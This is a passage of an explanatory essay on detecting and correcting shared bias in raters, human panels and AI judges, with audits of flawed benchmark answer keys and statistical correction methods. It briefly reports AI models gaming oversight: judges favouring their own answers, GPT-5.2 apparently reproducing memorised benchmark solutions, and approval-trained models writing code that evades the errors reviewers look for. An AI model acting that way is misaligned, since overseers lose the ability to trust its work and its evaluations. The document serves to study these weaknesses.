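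The AI annotators tended to disagree with the human labels on the same replies. Most of them matched about 85% of the labels. If their mismatches had been independent, all 20 would have matched the human label on only about 4% of replies, and at least 13 would have matched it on more than 99%. The actual figures were about 20% and 80%.

Easy replies could explain part of this pattern. To test this, Stolwijk and colleagues simulated annotators that were always right about the easiest 20% and made random errors on the rest. These simulated annotators still overlapped less than the real ones. The best match came from simulated annotators that randomly deviated from the AI annotators' majority label on the harder replies. They conclude that, outside the easiest 20%, the AI annotators agreed more with each other than with the human coders, which suggests a systematic bias. The simulations treated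 all the harder replies as equally difficult, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the overlap.

The study also can't show that the human labels were right. People can disagree about what makes a comment rational, and the coders may have shared a bias. But the choice of annotator clearly affected the conclusions. The human labels showed no significant link between satirical videos and rational replies. All the AI annotators found a positive link, and for most of them the difference from the human result was statistically significant. A researcher who checked the link with several AI annotators would have been reassured by their agreement.

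Choosing the AI annotator with the best validation score didn't help. Stolwijk and colleagues scored the annotators with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and found no significant relation between a higher score and a smaller bias in the links. For rationality, the annotators with higher F1 scores were further from the human result. The only annotators whose link didn't differ significantly from the human result used a prompt that seemed inferior by the standard measures.

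*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that AI models may share errors because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Some judges are even the same model with different instructions. By the formula used earlier for discussion panels, 20 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent judges.

Models from different companies can also err in the same direction. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model's verdicts correlated only 0.36 with the right answers, and the models tended to accept bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. A panel of such models would probably be too lenient about grammar, even if each came from a different company. However, linguists chose sentences that were hard for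 current AI models, so the test exaggerates how often the models share mistakes on ordinary text.

### Judges that favour their own answers

AI judges can also prefer answers that they wrote themselves. This is difficult to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers higher scores may be right that they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers. Their statistical model is roughly:

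judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

The self-bias applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bias only to answers from related models, such as an older version from the same company. β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25, so if two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

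Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this model to 5,364 answers from nine language models, which also served as the judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored its own answers too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured models from the same family. A developer who asks GPT-4o to choose between two systems should therefore be cautious about its choice if one of them is another GPT model.

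These estimates depend on the human scores. If people also overrate GPT-4o's style, the method will count part of GPT-4o's self-bias as good judgement. Random error in the human scores can instead make a judge look biased when it correctly rates its own answers as better, because the error obscures real differences between answers. Each human score was the mean of three trained raters, whose average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, although all three gave identical scores 81% of the time. Random error may explain part of the self-bias of strong models such as GPT-4o, but it is a less natural explanation for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

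To guard against such favouritism, Burkert and colleagues used judges from three companies in a separate translation test. They measured the judges' preference for their own models and checked the judges' scores against those of professional annotators. To make judging easier, they had a model translate an English text into another language and back, and the judges compared the two English versions, so they didn't need to be experts in Dzongkha or Fijian. Using several companies' models limits the influence of any one judge's favouritism but can't remove errors that all three judges make.

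### When people and AI judges disagree

When a judge and the panel disagree about a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, so an organisation can use disagreements to choose which answers to check. This is most useful when the judge is accurate and makes different mistakes from the panel. The first judge in the earlier example did worse than the second in validation, but its 23 disagreements with the panel include 19 of the panel's 20 mistakes. The second judge, which copies the panel, disagrees on only five answers, and the panel is wrong on just one of them.

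Low agreement with the panel doesn't by itself make a judge useful. A judge that tossed a coin would disagree with the panel on about 50 of the 100 answers, and the panel would be wrong on about ten of those. That is the same one-in-five error rate as among all 100 answers, so checking the disputed ones would be no better than checking answers at random. To find out whether a judge does better than this, an expert can check a sample of disputed answers and a sample of undisputed ones. If the panel is wrong much more often in the disputed sample, the judge's disagreements are worth following up.

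What the disputed answers have in common can also help show whether the panel or the AI judge is biased. If the judge repeatedly fails confident answers that the panel passed, the panel may be mistaking confidence for accuracy. If most disputes concern answers written by the judge's own model, and the judge always scores them higher than the panel does, the judge is more likely to be biased. Disagreements with no clear direction are more likely to come from random error.

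Some errors will never show up in this way, because people and AI judges both make them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that both tend to overlook misinformation and to be swayed by style and appeals to authority. The panel and every AI judge may therefore accept a false claim in a polished answer with an impressive reference. To find it, someone has to check the facts in answers that nobody disputed.

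## What if the reference standard is wrong or disputed?

Comparing a panel's ratings with a reference standard reveals the panel's errors only if the standard is right. Some standards record facts that anyone with enough time could check, such as whether a program runs. Others are the agreed scores of another panel, usually of experts, who may also share a bias. For qualities such as the beauty of a poem, there may be no single correct rating.

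### Wrong answers in the answer key

Factual standards can contain many mistakes even after careful checking. Some of the best evidence comes from developers' recent audits of several AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with reference answers or tests used to compare models.

SWE-bench measures whether AI systems can fix real problems in open-source software. A system reads a description of the problem, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes tests the system hasn't seen. The projects' own developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

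OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tasks. After passing an entry test, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for a new version called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI thought the rule was probably too strict but justified high confidence in the remaining tasks.

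Of the 500 tasks, OpenAI later audited 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. One task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests fail any solution without a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description. In its summary, OpenAI attributes all these flaws to the tests, though a fuller description would also have fixed many of them.

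The 59.4% can't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for failure. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the overall rate would be 82 in 500, or about 16%. The true rate could be higher, because some tests may accept wrong solutions, and an audit of failed tasks would rarely find those tests.

Three developers had approved each of the 82 flawed tasks in 2024, since a single objection would have removed it. A unanimous panel was therefore wrong about each one, unless the later reviewers were too strict. They weren't too strict about get_annotation, because anyone can search the task description and confirm that the name isn't there.

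Errors were also common in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in only about 1 problem in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revision released that June addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which implies a total of 350.

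The set of problems has changed since 2024, so the 5% and the 42% aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is so large that the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. A reviewer who reads the written solution instead of solving the problem from scratch may accept a wrong step the author took.

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public example problem contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had pointed out to Epoch AI before. The problem's author agreed about the formula but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense was too strong.

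### An audit of expert-written answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of academic subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, then checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the reference answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 questions and that the literature supported about half of the answers, while about a fifth depended on interpretation. According to an update to the post about the audit, the exam's makers did their own check and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a different counting rule.

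The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors partly to the review process, in which reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos also blames how the makers selected questions. They wanted an exam that the best AI models of the time would fail, and choosing questions the models failed made it more likely that questions with wrong reference answers would be included.

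Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the test's makers keep only the questions where current models' answers don't match the reference. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 sound questions remain. Nearly all the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The filtering alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%.

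Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged and revised 1,143, some for vague wording or faulty notation rather than a wrong answer. They classed the other 689 as uncertain, sometimes because experts couldn't agree. The average accuracy of eight AI models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

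That rise is weaker evidence for the corrections than it seems. Zhai and colleagues, who work for the AI developer Alibaba, had several models attempt each question and used their answers to help find faulty questions. If a correction adopts the answer that most models give, those models' scores will rise even if the answer is wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

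The exam still has no settled answer key. Besides the Alibaba version, there is HLE-Rolling, which the exam's original makers update regularly in response to feedback, according to Wikipedia's article on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

### What a faulty standard does to the scores

Suppose a fraction f of the reference answers is wrong. A model gives the right answer to a share p of the questions with sound reference answers, and gives the same *wrong* answer as the key to a share s of the others. Then

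score = p(1 − f) + s × f

If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only 80%. But if no model gives the same wrong answers, every model loses the same proportion of its score and the ranking stays the same. Something like this seems to have happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the benchmark's revision, all models scored higher and ranked in a similar order.

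Mistakes in the answer key can change how models rank if one model repeats them more often than another, just as an AI judge can outscore a more accurate one by copying a panel's mistakes. If 20% of the key is wrong, a model that gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and repeats none of the key's mistakes scores 72%. A less accurate model that gets 80% of those questions right but repeats half of the key's mistakes scores 74%.

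A model can learn those mistakes if its training data include the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and the software version that introduced it.

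### When the standard is another panel

Suppose crowd workers give an AI system's replies an average of 5 out of 7 for empathy, while experts give the same replies an average of 4. As with two raters, subtracting one average from the other cancels the true value and, apart from random error, leaves only the panels' biases:

crowd's average − experts' average = crowd's bias − experts' bias = 1

The crowd may be one point too generous, the experts may be one point too severe, or each panel may be half a point off. Each additional panel adds one independent difference between panels but also one unknown bias, so the unknown biases always outnumber the differences by one. Appealing to a better panel therefore leads to an endless regress.

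It is often reasonable to trust the experts more, because they know the subject and may have done better on questions with known answers. But the difference between the experts' average rating and the crowd's isn't evidence that the experts are right. In the study of empathic replies by Kumar and colleagues, the people who had asked for help rated most qualities more like the crowd than like the experts.

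Agreement between the experts who check a reference standard can't show that they are right, particularly if they reach it by discussion. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a 2024 project in which Nahum and colleagues asked two experts to re-examine labels that several AI models had disputed. As a sensible precaution, the experts weren't shown the original labels or the models' labels. Their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. *Beyond Agreement* presents this as an improvement in quality. Discussion may well have corrected some mistakes, but it would have raised kappa even if it hadn't. The experts also never saw items on which the AI models and the original annotators had made the same mistake.

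OpenAI had recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how hard it can be to find a final authority. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews found enough broken tasks to justify that decision, but the 30% estimate doesn't show which review was more accurate. Both also started from tasks flagged by the same automated filter, so they could both have missed flaws that the filter didn't catch.

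### Evidence that can end the regress

People can stop checking one judgement against another when they find evidence that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement. For example, running a program can settle a dispute about whether it works, if the tests are fair. If the tests are disputed, people can still check a narrow point, such as whether the description names a required function.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems for which AI systems must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each line of a proof without a panel's judgement. People still have to judge whether the formal version of each problem means the same as the original. An existing project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. It warns that these translations may contain errors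 and is seeking more expert review. For each problem, the experts only have to check a fairly simple statement instead of a long proof.

Another option is to choose problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, a powerful computer may take years to factor a huge number, but anyone can check the proposed factors by multiplying them together. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that two earlier benchmarks of unsolved problems took this approach.

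Later outcomes can also help. For example, researchers can use deaths from prostate cancer to check whether new biopsy scores predict risk better than old ones. But outcomes take time to appear, and many things besides the rated quality affect them.

If none of these is available, an independent method is still better than another panel of the same kind. FutureHouse checked experts' answers against published research, which may also be wrong. But an expert writing a question from memory and a laboratory measuring the answer probably wouldn't make the same mistake. This argument is weaker if the expert learned the answer from the same papers, since the expert would then repeat any mistake in them.

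### When there may be no correct rating

Tests and proofs can't help when a question has no right answer. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators can reflect real differences of interpretation, and Davani and colleagues warned in 2022 that majority voting can erase important differences between people. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) extends these arguments from ordinary annotators to experts.

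One argument for this view is that treating disagreement as error discards useful information. Suppose raters score two jokes for offensiveness from 1 to 7. Everyone gives the first joke a 4, while half the raters give the second a 1 and half give it a 7. Both jokes average 4, but a broadcaster would want to know that half the audience may find the second deeply offensive.

Anyone who calls a group biased must already have chosen a standard to compare it with. Suppose older readers give a poem an average of 6 and younger readers give it a 4. Younger readers are two points too severe if older readers are the standard, but older readers are two points too generous if younger readers are. If the standard is the average of all readers, which seems fairer, the apparent bias depends on how many of each group are on the panel. With equal numbers, the average is 5 and older readers appear one point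 too generous. If nine out of ten readers are older, the average is 5.8 and older readers appear only 0.2 points too generous, although nobody has changed their mind about the poem. A "bias" that changes with the panel's makeup in this way is not an error in anyone's judgement.

Experts can disagree in this way too. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher calls effective support and another calls giving away the answer. It argues that both judgments may be defensible, and that making the teachers agree on one label would remove a real ambiguity from the data.

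Lin and colleagues tried to get a small language model to predict how each of nine experts had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and market size. Without examples, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, but matched another only 2%. Adding an expert's written criteria to information about their background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that a single stable standard may not exist.

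This is fairly weak evidence. The experiment measured how well a model imitated each expert, and a larger model might have made better use of the criteria. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have been rationalising, because they described their criteria after scoring.

Experts can disagree about a question that does have a right answer. The future size of a market is hard to predict, but later sales can show whose estimate was closer, and an estimate ten times too high is an error rather than an equally valid perspective. Lin and colleagues found that the model had more trouble with qualities that required outside knowledge or a value judgement. These two need different treatment, because people can look up a missing fact but may still value different things when they know all the facts.

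Sometimes a vague question can be split into clearer ones. *Beyond Agreement* describes how Arhin and colleagues gave each text three labels instead of a single verdict on whether it was offensive. One label recorded whether the text contained offensive words, another took context into account, and the third was based on how the text would sound if a member of the group it mentioned had said it. People can disagree about whether a text is offensive while agreeing on whether it contains a particular word.

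### Judging ratings by what they achieve

Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger propose a different way to deal with such disputes in educational AI, where developers use human labels to train systems that tutor students or grade their work. They argue that developers should judge these labels by their validity and their effects on learning, not just by agreement. If teachers disagree about whether a hint was helpful, researchers can ask whether students learn more from tutors who give such hints.

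In one of their examples, 88 people training as tutors wrote responses to teaching situations and answered multiple-choice questions about the same skills. Human graders' scores for the written responses had a correlation of 0.42 with the multiple-choice scores, compared with 0.41 for one AI grader, GPT-4o, and 0.48 for another, LearnLM. So the AI graders did about as well as the human graders on this measure, which doesn't assume that the human scores were correct. With so few participants, though, the 95% confidence interval for the human graders' correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.58, which is too wide to show which grader was best. A multiple-choice test may also reward people for recognising a good response even if they couldn't write one.

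*Beyond Agreement* asks for stronger evidence, namely that a system built on the labels improves learning. It calls this "close-the-loop" validity. Its example is Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant that suggests teaching strategies based on those of experts. Tutors who had access to it asked more guiding questions, and their students mastered more of the material. This supports the experts' general idea of good teaching. But the researchers didn't measure whether each strategy was associated with more learning, so some strategies that experts rated highly may have contributed nothing.

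People can use this approach to test an expert consensus without asking more experts. It still involves a value judgement, because someone has to choose which outcome to measure. For example, one hint may improve tomorrow's test score, while another makes a student more curious about mathematics. If teachers disagree about which matters more, measuring both effects will clarify their disagreement but won't resolve it.

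### A factual answer, an essay and two poems

Suppose a panel passes an AI answer that gives the wrong date for a battle, because the answer sounds confident. On both views, the panel is still biased toward confident answers. People who think that disagreement carries information might ask whether the question was clear, for example whether it meant the start or the end of the battle, but once that is settled, the date is right or wrong. Thomas and colleagues would also reject the rating, because it isn't a valid measure of correctness and a student who relied on it would learn the wrong date.

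Essays are more complicated, because some claims of bias need a stronger standard than others. If raters who are supposed to judge an essay's argument give the same essay a higher mark when it is neatly handwritten, they are biased on either view, and we can say so without knowing the essay's true score. Teachers may disagree about what makes an argument good and still agree that handwriting isn't part of it.

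The claim that a whole panel marks half a point too generously needs more support. Someone who regards different marks as legitimate interpretations can make sense of it only if an examination board has fixed the scale, for instance by publishing a sample essay that counts as a 4. The panel can then misapply the board's scale, even if that scale isn't the only correct one. Thomas and colleagues would look mainly at whether the marks serve their purpose. If many students who narrowly pass then struggle on the next course, the panel may be too generous, or the pass mark may be too low.

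If one group of teachers values originality and another values clear structure, it is harder to call either biased. On the pluralist view, they have different ideas of a good essay. Thomas and colleagues could still compare how much students improve after feedback from each group. If feedback from the teachers who value structure helps students more by both groups' standards, the other group has a reason to reconsider. If each group's feedback improves a different quality, the comparison doesn't show that either group is wrong.

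We can't claim that readers prefer the worse of two poems if we accept the pluralist view. We can't claim it on the view of Thomas and colleagues either, unless the poem has a purpose. A teacher who wants a poem that helps children learn about rhyme can test which one works better, but that doesn't make it the better poem.

If the readers tend to choose whichever poem they read first, their choices are still partly an effect of the order. Their choices may also be a poor guide to what other people like. Suppose 80% of students prefer poem A, but only 30% of older readers do. A magazine whose readers are half students and half older people asks a panel of students and concludes that 80% of its readers will prefer poem A. The correct figure is 55%, so the panel's estimate is 25 points too high, even though none of the students is wrong about which poem they prefer.

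## How can a panel's shared bias be found and corrected?

Once an organisation has found a standard it can defend, checking a sample of ratings against it is usually enough to estimate how far the panel is off and in which direction. The organisation can then correct the panel's averages, or change how the raters work so that they make fewer of the same mistakes.

### Six checks, from strongest to weakest

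The strongest check is to mix reference items into the raters' ordinary work without identifying them. Raters should then score these items as they usually do, and comparing their scores with the reference values gives the size and direction of any shared bias. Testing programmes already use reference items to monitor raters on a large scale. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, studied raters who had each scored at least 480 "check essays" during Georgia's 2013 high school writing test. On average, they matched the experts' score exactly about 65% of the time. With 480 essays, chance typically changes one rater's figure by only about two percentage points. Monitoring records can also help explain errors. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, used them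 to separate the effects of the student's response, the rater and the scoring conditions on accuracy.

Reference items give a false picture of raters' accuracy if raters recognise them and take extra care, or if they are easier than the rest of the work. The second problem is hard to avoid because people prefer items with undisputed scores, which tend to be easier. For his experiment, Raczynski had four experts independently score about 175 essays, and he left out those on which they split evenly. Among the essays he kept, raters who had trained on their own matched the experts' scores for ideas on about 79% of essays when all four experts had agreed, but on only 63% when one expert had differed by a point. An organisation that uses only undisputed items will therefore overestimate its raters' accuracy.

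Planted errors are useful when there are too few reference answers. Someone takes a sound answer, changes one fact or one line of code, and gives the two versions to different raters. If the raters pass 95% of the sound versions and 60% of the altered ones, they are missing most of the planted errors. The sound versions are needed for comparison because a rater who fails every answer would catch every planted error.

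Researchers can also build items to a chosen level of quality. In *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979), Borman set target scores for 16 recruiters and managers on qualities such as building rapport. He had scripts written to match the targets and filmed actors performing them. For most qualities, the average ratings of 14 experts followed the targets closely, with a median correlation of 0.91. The lowest was 0.42, so the scripts didn't always show what their writers intended. Some of the experts had written scripts or acted in the films, which may have made the match look better, although nobody rated their own performance.

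The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the errors the model makes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval produced programs that avoided the mistakes people usually look for. A panel could catch every planted bug of the usual kind and still miss most of the bugs in such programs.

Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant as a test. If graders approve AI-written code and a company uses it, crashes will expose some of the undeserved passes. But the company probably won't run the code that graders rejected, so it won't learn about undeserved failures unless it also tests a random sample of the rejected programs.

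A second panel helps most if its members had different training, because they are less likely to share the first panel's mistakes. If the panels' averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least one panel is biased. The difference doesn't show which one, as with the crowd's and experts' ratings of empathy, and comparing the panels can't reveal a bias they share. The second panel is therefore most useful for choosing disputed items that someone can check against evidence.

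Rescoring old items detects drift. If this year's raters give last year's essays 0.2 points more than last year's raters did, the two years' averages aren't comparable. As with the re-read prostate biopsies, the change doesn't show whether the old or the new scores are closer to the truth, and both may be too high.

The weakest check, though one of the easiest, is to take answers that are all correct and test whether their length or tone predicts their scores. If long answers average 4.4 and short ones 4.0, the panel may be rewarding length itself, or it may be right to score them higher, since a longer answer can explain more. Rewriting the same answer in a more confident tone, as Hosking and colleagues did with assertiveness, removes much of this doubt. Both methods can reveal only preferences that someone suspected, and neither can detect a panel that scores every answer half a point too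 high.

### How many items an audit needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a panel's average score is too high or too low. For each audited item, it subtracts the reference score from the panel's score. If σ is the standard deviation of these differences, the number of items it needs is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / bias]²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a bias of the stated size (80% power). For a bias of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 88 items.

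| Average bias to detect | Items needed if σ = 1 | Expert time at 30 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 32 | 16 hours |
| 0.3 points | 88 | 44 hours |
| 0.2 points | 197 | 99 hours |
| 0.1 points | 785 | 393 hours |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many items. Having more raters score the same 88 items doesn't help much, because averaging reduces only the part of σ that comes from individual errors.

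An organisation can audit far fewer items if it knows which kind of answer its panel tends to misjudge. Suppose a fifth of the answers are confident, and the panel overrates those by an average of half a point but scores the rest correctly. Its average bias is then only 0.1 points, and a random audit would need 785 items to detect it reliably, while an audit of confident answers alone would need 32. The auditors have to select these answers by a visible feature such as tone, because they can't know which answers are wrong before checking them. The result applies only to confident answers, so estimating the panel's overall bias requires a sample of the others too.

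For pass-or-fail grading, an organisation needs up to 96 wrong answers to estimate, within about ten percentage points, what share of wrong answers a panel catches. If only one answer in five is wrong, it will have to check nearly 500 randomly chosen answers to find that many. Planting errors avoids this search, which is part of its appeal.

### What the average difference can hide

Ratings can be inaccurate even when their average difference is zero, because opposite errors cancel. In an example from Raczynski, all 16 of a rater's scores are wrong by one point, eight too high and eight too low. The average difference is zero, but the average size of the errors is one point. An audit should report both figures.

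Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, went further and divided the squared error into four parts. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, was criticising studies in which people predicted how others would describe themselves on a questionnaire. His journal article of 1955 made the four parts well known, and researchers have since applied them to ratings. When a panel grades several AI models on several qualities, they are:

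- *elevation*: the panel's overall average is too high or too low
- *differential elevation*: it misjudges which models are better overall
- *stereotype accuracy*: it misjudges which qualities are generally strong or weak across the models
- *differential accuracy*: it misjudges the particular strengths and weaknesses of each model, once the other three errors have been removed

The last two names are confusing because a large value means a large error. Suppose a panel grades two models for correctness and clarity, and its only mistake is giving model A two extra points for correctness.

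| | Correctness, reference | Correctness, panel | Clarity, reference | Clarity, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean squared error is 1, and each of Cronbach's four parts contributes 0.25. The panel's overall average is half a point too high (the elevation error). The panel also scores model A half a point above model B overall, when A should be half a point below. It understates the gap between the two models' correctness and their clarity, and it overlooks model A's particular weakness. Subtracting half a point from every score removes the elevation error but leaves model A ahead of model B.

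A single mistake can affect all four parts, so they may not correspond to four separate faults in the raters. Cronbach warned researchers against reading psychological meaning into what may be a mathematical artefact. The parts are more useful for choosing a correction. Researchers can correct an elevation error by adjusting every rating by the same amount, and a differential elevation error by adjusting each model's ratings separately.

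Borman argues that differential accuracy is usually the only appropriate measure, because people typically want to know how well a rater can rank others on some quality. This makes sense for an employer who wants to hire the best applicant, but less so for an examination with a fixed pass mark, where elevation affects who passes.

### Engelhard's accuracy model

Raters often score different reference items, so one rater may match the experts more often simply because her items were easier. Engelhard's model of 1996 allows for this. Wind gives it in the following form:

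ln(probability of matching the experts / probability of not matching them) = rater's accuracy − difficulty of the paper

Difficulty here means how hard a paper is to score correctly, not how well the student wrote it. A rater with an accuracy of 1.5 has a 73% chance of matching the experts on a paper with a difficulty of 0.5, and a 38% chance on a paper with a difficulty of 2. In his study of the German listening test, Eckes used a version of this model with separate terms for the candidate and the question.

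The model resembles the Rasch model for severity, but it can detect shared errors because it analyses whether ratings match an outside standard. If the whole panel becomes less accurate, all its members' accuracy estimates can fall together. If the panel goes wrong only on certain papers, the model treats those papers as difficult. The most difficult papers are therefore a good place to look for shared bias that affects only some papers, though a paper may also be difficult because raters split between two neighbouring scores.

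To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to know whether the wrong ratings were too high or too low, which a record of matches and mismatches doesn't show. Wang, Engelhard and Wolfe tried to recover this information in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Rater-Mediated Assessments Using an Unfolding Model*, with a model that divides ratings into accurate ones, those below the expert's score and those above it. They call the approach promising. *A Family of Rater Accuracy Models* (2015) tested a version of Engelhard's model that records several sizes of error, not just matches and mismatches. But an organisation that still has the original scores can just count how many ratings were too high and how many were too low.

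An outside standard can also set the zero point in the ordinary severity model. Eckes set the expert's severity at zero, and the nine raters then ranged from −0.02 to 0.26 logits, with an average of about 0.15. If he had set the raters' average at zero, they would have ranged from about −0.17 to 0.11, and the results would not have shown their shared severity.

### Correcting an average score

Suppose a panel gives an AI system's answers an average of 4.1 out of 5. Experts then score 100 of those answers, chosen at random, and the panel's scores are 0.4 points higher than theirs on average. The corrected average is

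4.1 − 0.4 = 3.7

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated bias is 1/√100 = 0.1. The 95% interval is then about 3.5 to 3.9, if the panel has rated enough answers for its own average to have almost no sampling error.

In 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version of this method called *prediction-powered inference*. It combines many cheap scores with a few trusted ones:

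estimate = average cheap score on all items + average of (trusted score − cheap score) on audited items

The method was designed for machine predictions, but a panel's ratings can be used in their place. It assumes that the audited items are representative and the trusted scores are right, but not that the panel's ratings are accurate.

The organisation could instead ignore the panel and average the experts' 100 scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would be 3.4 to 4.0, so using the panel's ratings makes the estimate more precise. This advantage shrinks as the differences between the panel and the experts become more variable. If they vary more than the experts' scores do, this simple correction gives a wider interval than the experts' scores alone.

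Correcting the average doesn't fix individual scores. In the example, subtracting 0.4 from each score would still leave a typical error of about a point. Raczynski similarly objects to adjusting scores for a rater's estimated severity, because a severe rater may have scored a particular essay correctly, and the adjustment would then make that score wrong. He considers it more conservative to have experts review work close to a pass mark when they suspect the rater, since errors matter most there.

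Individual scores may also need less spread. Cronbach showed that the best spread of a judge's estimates equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the truth. Suppose a teacher's estimates of pupils' IQs correlate 0.4 with their real scores, which have a standard deviation of 16. If the estimates vary as much as the real scores, the teacher's typical error is 17.5 points, even when the average is right. Giving every pupil the class average would reduce it to 16. The best spread is 6.4, which reduces the error to 14.7. The same principle applies to a panel whose high scores are partly due to luck or shared bias. An audit can estimate how far to pull the scores toward the average, but doing so won't change the items' ranking.

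### Correcting a pass rate

Pass rates need a correction for two kinds of mistake. If p is the true share of right answers, then

pass rate = p × (share of right answers passed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers passed)

Solving for p gives

p = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

Suppose graders pass 80% of a model's answers. An audit finds that they pass 95% of right answers and fail 60% of wrong ones, so they pass 40% of wrong ones. Then

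p = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the answers are right. If the audit covered 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 80%, even if the pass rate has no sampling error.

The graders' error rates must be measured on answers from the model being evaluated. Suppose a second model also has a pass rate of 80%, but its mistakes are more convincing, so graders pass 60% of them. Then only 57% of its answers are right. An organisation that used an average rate of 50% for both models would conclude that each gets 67% right, and would miss the 16-point difference between them. In the earlier ranking example, too, graders passed different shares of the two models' wrong answers. Developers also need to measure the rates again after further training on human approval, since the model's mistakes may have become more persuasive.

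The correction works badly when graders can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. If they pass 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the estimated share of right answers by 20 points.

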